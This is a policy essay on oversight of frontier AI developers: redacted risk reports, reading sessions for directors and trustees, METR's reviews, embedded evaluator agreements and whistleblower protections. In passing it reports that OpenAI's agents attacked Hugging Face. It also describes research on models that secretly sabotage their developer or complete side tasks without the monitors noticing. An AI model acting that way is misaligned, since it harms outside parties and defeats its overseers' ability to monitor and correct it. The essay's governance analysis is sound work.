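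The Trask and colleagues report openly describes the pilot's weaknesses. Google's model needed proprietary code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, much like the problem the Huawei inspectors had. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is trustworthy if the cloud company and the chip maker have no reason to conspire against the user, but here the cloud company also owned the model. A more suspicious evaluator could ask for another company's machines, such as Microsoft's, which the 2024 trial used.

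The largest models will need many processors working together, which nobody in these trials attempted. The trials also didn't establish whether the method suits the most hazardous tests. AVERI's staff had to read the model's answers to judge them, so an enclave wouldn't stop a careless evaluator from leaking dangerous instructions. It would also hide the evaluator's questions from the developer, who could otherwise log them, notice a strange one and end the evaluator's access.

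The two sides could have the enclave release only scores, but then no human would check whether the answers were correct. In the example case, that check is the main reason for involving the evaluator, so she should use logged queries. The enclave is better when the questions are secret, as a nuclear weapons agency's would be, or when an evaluator wants to reuse the same questions on every new model.

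### Does a trustee ever need the weights?

A trustee who received the weights would have an enormous file of numbers that she couldn't interpret. She would have to rent specialised processors and hire engineers to run the model before she could ask it a single question. She would also need security as good as the developer's, because her copy would be just as useful to a thief.

The best argument for giving the evaluator her own copy of the file anyway is that every other method depends on the developer's cooperation. Without one, the developer could show her a weaker or better-behaved version, read her questions and prepare for them, or end her access when her results began to look bad.

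But a trustee can guard against all three risks without a copy. The hash and the record of settings make it hard to swap versions unnoticed, and an enclave can hide the test questions from the developer. If the developer cuts off the evaluator, the trustee will know within a day, and its power to replace directors is a better remedy than running its own copy of the model. The hash is only as reliable as the process that produces it, so the evaluator should watch the developer's engineers compute it or have an enclave attest to it.

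The trustee needs a test by someone she has reason to trust and a report she can understand. Britain already gets something like this from the AI Security Institute. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release, the institute tested it and within a week published a warning about the model's ability to break into critical infrastructure, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. A trustee in London could act on that warning without knowing where the weights were.

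There may be rare cases in which a tester should hold the weights. A government laboratory might refuse to put nuclear secrets on any machine outside its own facilities, even in an enclave. That would justify transferring the weights under guard to the laboratory, but not to a trustee.

### A two-hour session for the example case

The developer in the example case could hold one reading session at its San Francisco office for the director and both trustees. Two days earlier, it should send them the ordinary background material to read on managed laptops, so that they can spend the session on the material the developer doesn't want to leave the building.

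The reading room should hold only twenty pages. They would contain the scores with and without safeguards, the known faults of the tests, the evaluator's report, the written objections of the two staff members who want a delay, and the short notice about the software flaw. They would omit the names of the pathogen and the software, any laboratory instructions, and the lawyers' opinion on negligence, so both trustees could read them without raising export or privilege problems.

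| Minutes | What happens | Who is in the room |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The custodian explains the rules and locks away phones | The three overseers and the custodian |
| 10–60 | They read, with two and a half minutes for each page | The same |
| 60–90 | They ask questions | The same, plus the evaluator and one of the staff members who want a delay |
| 90–120 | The director reads selected transcripts, if he still doubts the summary | The director, the custodian and a virologist who may lawfully see the transcripts |

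The custodian should be a security officer who doesn't report to anyone in charge of the release. As in the court orders, the custodian watches for copying and does not otherwise monitor what the readers do or say. Executives who want the release should stay away, because staff will find it hard to explain their objections in front of the people they disagree with. The executives can make their case at the board meeting.

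The trustees don't need the transcripts, so they can talk alone in another room for the last half hour. The evaluator also leaves the reading room unless her export licence has arrived. If it hasn't, the virologist could stand in for her on the pathogen questions. The adviser isn't invited to any of the session while still working for the investor.

Each reader writes on numbered sheets. Notes from the first 90 minutes, including scores, questions, disagreements and the reader's own opinion, may leave the building. The outside virologist first checks them for anything hazardous that came up in conversation, strikes it out in front of the reader and initials the change. If the developer's staff checked the notes, they would learn which way each overseer was leaning. The director's notes on the transcripts stay behind in an envelope that he seals himself, and the custodian returns it to him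 unopened whenever he comes back.

He should be able to return, because two hours is enough to find out that a test had a serious fault but perhaps not to decide how much the fault matters. The developer should hold the session at least a week before the vote and keep the room free for a second one.

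## Redaction: who sees the full version and who checks the cuts

Before its reading session, the developer in the example case has to remove the names of the pathogen and the software from the twenty pages. The director and the trustees then have to trust that the developer removed nothing else important. Readers of a redacted document can't judge a cut without seeing the missing words, so someone with a fuller version has to check the cuts for them.

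### One report in several versions

Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, one risk report can exist in several versions.

| Reader | What Anthropic sends | What Anthropic may remove |
|---|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The final report | Nothing |
| Other regular-clearance staff | A minimally redacted report | Passages that fall under the grounds below |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | "The underlying Risk Report" and staff feedback | No stated rule |
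| Formal external reviewers | The whole report, or the sections in their field | Only what the law or the company's legal rights require |
| The public | The published report | Passages that fall under the grounds below |

Anthropic names four grounds for cutting a passage from the public or staff version: legal obligation, intellectual property protection, public safety, and individual privacy. It doesn't treat the list as complete. The legal ground includes contracts with third parties, so the company has some control over it through the confidentiality clauses it chooses to sign.

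Before July, the policy promised the full report to all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic narrowed this to at least 200 people because some facts that matter to the risk assessment may be too sensitive to share with everyone in a growing company. Most employees are now in much the same position as the public. They may be slightly worse off, because Anthropic promises to disclose every cut in the public version and try to explain it briefly, but makes no such promise about the staff version.

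Marking the cuts matters because it shows a trustee what to ask about. If the developer cut material from the section on training data and rewrote the section to hide the gap, the trustee wouldn't know that anything was missing.

### When an outsider has to check

Anthropic must get a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled or soon will, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the pace looks likely to increase further.

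A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. But Anthropic alone decides whether a model is highly capable, so a significantly redacted report on a model just below that threshold needs no outside review unless the Trust asks for one. The trustees didn't ask for a review of the August report, and the blogger thezvi thought they should at least ask for one next time.

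The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the executives have decided what to deploy. The review can influence the company's next decision, but it may come too late for a director who wants to read it before a release. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

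Besides assessing the risk analysis, the reviewer answers four questions about the cuts, without revealing their content:

1. **Scope.** What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. **Justification.** Does the reviewer agree with the reasons Anthropic gave the public?
3. **Balance.** Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
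4. **Materiality.** Do any of the cuts bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the report?

The question about materiality is too narrow. Suppose a reviewer agrees that a model is safe, but only because of a table that was redacted from the public version. On a literal reading, she has nothing to report because she doesn't disagree, but the public would want to know that her agreement depends on that table. A reviewer should also say which redacted material she needed to see in order to agree.

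### METR's first three reviews

METR did say this in its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025. The report was about sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It had cut passages that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive details without enough public benefit (Anthropic (2025)).

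According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the report with and without the cuts, a draft critique by an internal team at Anthropic, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. They also interviewed staff and asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its argument depended on.

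METR found that the cuts were small and justified on balance, and that Anthropic had marked each one in place. The only cuts that mattered to METR's own assessment concerned how far the models differed in capability from each other and from an earlier model. METR agreed that these details should stay secret but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The final public version accordingly disclosed that METR had received and relied on an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, but it didn't give the figure.

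In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five cuts, each with a footnote. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These corrections are minor, but making them required access to the full version.

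METR did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave out of the report what it told the reviewers in private correspondence, and some of that was important. Anthropic told them that an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report claimed. It also told them that an automated scan for bad incentives in the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. (Staff had checked that the unscanned tasks didn't look more worrying than the rest.)

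Neither fact was ever in the report, so neither was redacted. The public knows about them because METR put them in its review. A company that wanted to hide something could therefore avoid the redaction rules by leaving it out of the first draft.

Outside reviewers can catch plain mistakes. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's size and wording, and said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

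Redaction can also work across several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with a statement that, except where METR noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. That statement can be very informative to an overseer, provided METR was free to leave it out if it wasn't true.

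### When the company cuts the review

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic could cut material from METR's reports as well as its own. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

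A veto gives Anthropic more control than its own policy allows in a formal external review. Under the policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Jurkovic and his colleagues began before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

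The largest cuts came in November, in METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR concluded that the company's improvement of its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier.

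Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study, but METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR accordingly states at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

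Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what drove the speedup would give rivals a roadmap and so worsen the risks that worried METR.

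This argument is reasonable, because if rapid progress is dangerous, a recipe for faster progress is an information hazard. But the recipe was also commercially sensitive, as McCandlish acknowledged, and it is worth a great deal of money to a company that was about to sell shares to the public. An outsider can't tell which motive decided any particular cut. METR could at least say which cuts fitted the stated reason and which seemed to go further.

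A cut can also change the impression a true sentence gives. In its public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version expressed more doubt, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a figure above two plausible. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

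A reader of the public sentence might have imagined a figure of 1.3. The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is part of the test for a highly capable model, and a model that meets the test must be reviewed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The trustees could have reached the same view only if their copy of the report included the doubt.

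### Can a reviewer vouch for what nobody else can see?

A reviewer who has both the full and redacted versions can compare them line by line and check that the developer marked every cut, that its reasons fit the removed text, and that the remaining text doesn't mislead. Two competent reviewers would usually give the same answers, so the public loses little by relying on one.

Readers can rely less on a reviewer's word when the reviewer has to interpret the redacted evidence. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence in its November study had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. NDTV also mentions disagreements within METR's team. A reader who accepts that METR honestly reported what most of its staff believed still can't tell, without seeing the evidence, whether she would have agreed with the minority.

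A reviewer who depends on the company for future access may also hesitate to complain about the company's cuts. METR's conduct in November is fairly good evidence against this worry, since METR put its complaint in its opening lines. It could do so because the arrangement gave it the right to disclose the cuts. A company could offer a less demanding reviewer worse terms next time, so it should publish the terms before the review begins, when nobody knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

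The harder objection is that a reviewer can't assess documents the company never offered her. METR has found some partial remedies. In 2025 it asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. Its checklist also required the company to confirm important assumptions in writing, which makes it harder to keep quiet about a problem without lying. Anthropic's answers remain unpublished. Interviews help too, because an engineer may mention a test that isn't in the documents.

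The employees who receive the unredacted report are another safeguard, but they can only object to omissions they know about. Anthropic also plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that 200 employees received the unredacted report, but not that the report was complete.

Accident investigators are better placed than reviewers of a report, because an accident leaves evidence that the company didn't prepare for them. Hugging Face, for example, had its own evidence of the July attack by OpenAI's agents and disclosed it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. That month METR published its views on what access outside investigators of AI misbehaviour might need and how they should share their findings (METR, *Updates*). An investigator should ask for the original logs and a list of any that are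 missing, rather than the company's summary.

### What the law adds

A regulator with a legal right to the full text can read it without the developer's invitation. California's SB 53 gives outsiders less access than that, but it limits what a developer can cut from the safety framework and model reports that the law makes it publish. The law allows cuts to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Unlike Anthropic's list, this one is complete, so a developer can't cut a passage just because it is commercially sensitive, unless it contains a trade secret.

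The developer must also describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. The attorney general could then demand that text in an investigation. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could break the law by making a cut that leaves the rest of a document misleading. But Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in documents separate from its scaling policy, and the law's redaction rules may not apply to a risk report it publishes voluntarily.

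The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further, letting state officials read a developer's safety protocol with only the cuts that federal law required. The state has since rewritten the Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, to follow California's more closely.

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models give the regulator, the EU's AI Office, their safety framework and a report on each model, essentially without cuts. The public may get only a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

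The European approach deals with the reviewer's dependence on the company, as long as the regulator has enough specialists to read what it receives. It does less for a trustee, who isn't entitled to the regulator's copy. Officials who have read that copy may not be free to tell her what her version leaves out.

### The cuts in the example case

The developer in the example case should keep a list of every cut it makes. For the main passages at issue, the list would look like this:

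| Passage | Treatment in the overseers' twenty pages | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The pathogen's name and the model's laboratory advice | Cut for public safety, and for export control if it applies | The outside virologist |
| The name of the flawed software | Cut because of the embargo | A security specialist from outside the company |
| The lawyers' opinion on negligence | Cut as legal advice | The director |
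| The two staff members' wish to delay the release | Left in, without their names if they prefer | Everyone at the session |

No single person should check all the cuts. Showing the virologist the lawyers' opinion could waive legal privilege. The director may lawfully read both the opinion and the transcripts, but he can't judge whether a sentence about a pathogen is dangerous. The evaluator could do the virologist's part once she has any export licence she needs.

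Each checker should sign a short statement for the front of the twenty pages. In it, the checker should confirm that the developer marked every cut the checker examined and gave an accurate reason for it, and should say whether the checker's opinion of the release depends on the missing text. If the virologist thinks the model is safe to release only because of something she read in the transcripts, the trustees need to know that before they rely on her opinion.

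The virologist should compare the pages with the original test records, not just with the developer's uncut draft, because a failed test that the staff left out of the draft won't appear on any list of cuts.

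## What overseers may tell the public

Suppose the virologist who checks the cuts in the example case decides the model isn't safe to release. She can tell the director and the trustees, who can raise this with the executives. Whether any of them can tell the public depends on the kind of confidentiality duty they have. A director's duty comes from company law, a trustee's or adviser's from a contract, and an evaluator's from publication terms that her employer agreed with the developer.

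### Who can enforce silence

| Overseer | Source of the duty | Who can enforce it | What the overseer can do without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Duty of loyalty to the company | The company, or stockholders suing on its behalf | Vote against the release, have the objection recorded in the minutes, resign |
| Trustee | Contract and the trust's own documents | The company, and anyone else the documents name | Object in writing, vote with other trustees to replace directors, resign |
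| Adviser | Contract | The company | Give an unfavourable opinion, withdraw an earlier one, stop work |
| Evaluator | Her employer's agreement with the developer, and any she signed herself | The developer and her employer | Report the danger to the developer, refuse to endorse its conclusion, stop testing |

Delaware law treats confidentiality as part of a director's duty of loyalty, so a company can sue a director who gives its test results to a journalist. Many charters spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, but a charter can't spare them from paying damages for disloyalty. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest against profit. That duty lets the board as a whole choose safety over revenue, but it doesn't let a director who lost the vote publish the results.

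If a director resigns from a listed company, the public may find out why. US securities rules give the company four business days to disclose that he left over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and it must publish any letter he wrote about the disagreement. Thomas Perkins left Hewlett-Packard's board in 2006 to protest how the company had investigated leaks to journalists, but the company reported only that he had resigned. In 2007, the SEC found that the company should have disclosed the reason. The rule will apply to Anthropic once its shares are listed. A director who resigns from a private company loses his vote and his right to see records, and must still keep the company's secrets.

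Directors who act without explaining themselves can also fail. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said little more than that he had not been consistently candid. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of staff signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. He was back within days. A fuller explanation might not have changed the outcome, but the staff were judging the decision without having seen the evidence for it.

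A trustee's vote can be more informative than anything she is free to say, because outsiders will notice if a trust removes a director and will ask why. Advisers have no vote, so they should get the company to agree in advance not to cite opinions they have withdrawn.

US courts often refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities. But recklessly releasing an AI model may be legal, so none of these overseers can count on courts doing so.

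### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment, saying that outside assessors at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, adds that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

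Reuters' unnamed sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that an evaluator's staff could take those secrets to a competitor. One source said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

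Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Companies reasonably fear leaks, since an evaluator may examine several competitors in a year. A ban on working for two competitors at once addresses that fear directly, whereas a right to approve the evaluator's reports also lets a company suppress criticism that contains no trade secrets.

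### Anthropic's agreement with METR

By 8 October the talks with Anthropic had become easier, according to one of Reuters' sources, and a week later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. The six METR employees can use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk staff do, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR can question the redactions in public without revealing the redacted text.

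These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, as Reuters reported:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

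METR's terms come close to what Amodei promised, but the first tier's terms don't, because an evaluator who needs approval to publish is under editorial control. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. So the outside reviewer of the findings most like the pathogen finding in the example case has the least freedom to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

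Anthropic justifies the approval stage by saying that a new evaluator needs time to learn how Anthropic's models operate and to establish a working relationship. This is a good reason to let Anthropic comment on drafts, but a weaker reason to give it a veto, since it could publish a reply to a new evaluator's mistakes.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations with much narrower assignments.

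| Assessor | What it will examine | Team and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | A second study, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, then about eight more in early 2027 |
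| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI |

Goodfire's work is the least like an outside check. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. (Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.)

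Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for further access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

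Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation will still get the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

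That committee can halt a release, so a warning about an unreleased model would reach people who could act on it. Transluce would not tell the public about the warning or whether the committee had heeded it.

Apollo plans two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. Under terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

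### The attestation rule

Apollo can't publish a claim based on what an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in June. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs, it can report the gap. If the logs are missing, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI might then correct a real mistake, since engineers misremember dates and repeat rumours. But by asking, Apollo also reveals what one of the company's employees said, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who said it.

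OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

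### Do the agreements keep the promises?

OpenAI's terms fall well short of "employee-like access", as Transluce itself says. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run OpenAI chose for it. thezvi thinks the largest omission is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

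In its defence, OpenAI says that the programme is a first phase, that nobody has yet agreed standards for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive models and tools its researchers use. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro notes that these commitments include independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how much access an assessor needs.

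Starting with small pilots is sensible, because a badly planned one could leak secrets or waste everyone's time. But these agreements don't provide the level of access Altman promised. Transluce's planned second assessment, which is supposed to be broader and deeper, will be a fair test of whether OpenAI means to provide that access.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The rules about talking to employees matter more because, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

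Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

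Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied leaking any and called the stated reason a pretext.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI has not published the details. An employer can have good legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal, so its silence doesn't prove that the researchers are right.

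Whoever is right, an engineer who hears that two colleagues lost their jobs after talking to evaluators, and who can't find out what they did wrong, will probably say less to the next evaluator. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. A written rule would help honest employees comply and make it harder for a manager to invent a violation afterwards.

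### Whom whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell their directors about those reports at least once a quarter.

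The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so an engineer who tells METR about a hidden danger could be unprotected, even if METR works on site.

Independent directors, trustees and outside evaluators aren't employees of the developer, so SB 53's protection doesn't cover them. Advisers or contractors might be covered if a court decided that they were really employees, whatever their contracts called them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

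SB 53 also required the state's emergency services office to set up a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. A trustee could use it, but the law wouldn't protect her from a lawsuit for breach of contract. A dangerous test result also doesn't usually count as a critical safety incident, because the law's definition mostly covers cases where something has already gone wrong.

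Federal securities law covers more kinds of people but fewer kinds of wrongdoing. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede an individual from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Trustees, advisers and evaluators can rely on it. The rule would help someone report that a developer had falsely told investors its tests found nothing serious, but not that a developer had been reckless and honest with investors about it.

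The European Union's whistleblower directive protects far more overseers. It covers contractors, shareholders, non-executive directors and suppliers' staff, and in some cases it protects people who go straight to the public about an imminent danger. It applies to breaches of EU law, now including the AI Act. British law protects "workers", who include many contractors. In 2024 a British appeal tribunal held that an unpaid charity trustee might also qualify, and sent his case back for another decision. The London trustee would still need advice on whether a British court would hear a complaint about an American company.

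These laws are mostly written for cases in which the whistleblower's employer retaliates. But a developer may punish an evaluator and her employer by not inviting them back, even if her employer fully supports her.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, before such laws existed for AI, and said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped contract terms that had required departing staff to keep silent and had allowed the company to cancel their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

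### Does a silent overseer reassure anyone?

An overseer who can't speak publicly can still protect the public by voting well or by telling a committee that can stop a release what she has found. But her silence gives people outside the company no reason to feel safer, since she would be silent regardless of what she had found.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 100 releases are dangerous, and that an overseer who is free to object does so in 80% of the dangerous cases and, by mistake, in 10% of the safe ones. She then stays silent about 4 dangerous releases and 72 safe ones. An outsider who hears no objection can lower their estimate of the chance that a release is dangerous from 20% to about 5% (4 in 76).

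| The overseer's position | Objects if the release is dangerous | Objects if it is safe | Chance of danger if she is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden to speak | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Free to speak, but afraid of losing access | 30% | 10% | 16% |
| Free to speak and secure | 80% | 10% | 5% |

The right to object has little value to the public if overseers are afraid to use it. METR and Redwood have been unusually open about this pressure. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgement when they drafted,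 edited and redacted the report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that publishing more can't remove the need for confidential checks, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors already work this way. They keep their clients' secrets, but readers know what an auditor's standard opinion means, and an auditor who can't get enough evidence may have to decline to give one and say so. When a listed American company changes auditors, it must disclose certain disagreements and publish a letter in which the old auditor says whether the company's account is correct. The public can learn about the dispute without seeing the ledgers. (An auditor must still be willing to object, as Enron's investors discovered.)

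### Three statements an overseer could always make

A developer could promise that every overseer may always tell the public three things:

- She disagrees with the company's conclusion or decision.
- The company refused her access to something she needed.
- A redaction matters to her conclusion.

The agreements of late 2026 contain parts of this. METR can challenge Anthropic's redactions, Apollo can report a refused attestation, and Transluce can list refused requests. The largest gap is that Transluce can't publish results about internal models. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so models can be dangerous even when the public can't use them. If Transluce found such a model dangerous and the committee did nothing, a right to say "we disagree with OpenAI's conclusion about an internal model" would at least let Transluce alert legislators and journalists.

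Companies will object that even a vague statement can leak a secret. Saying only "I disagree with the release" would not help someone trying to grow a pathogen. A statement about a redaction is riskier, because an attacker can learn from it which part of a report contains something important. Naming only a broad chapter, such as biology, would usually be safe. If a report concerns a single unpatched flaw, or if the report's existence is classified, the overseer may have to leave out the subject altogether.

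A more serious difficulty is that a company may be unable to answer a trustee who announces that she disagrees, because the evidence that would settle the dispute is secret. The public also can't tell whether she is disputing wording or warning of a catastrophe. She should therefore say whether she would have made a different decision, and the company should be able to publish a reply beside her statement. A second evaluator could then read the evidence and say which of them is right.

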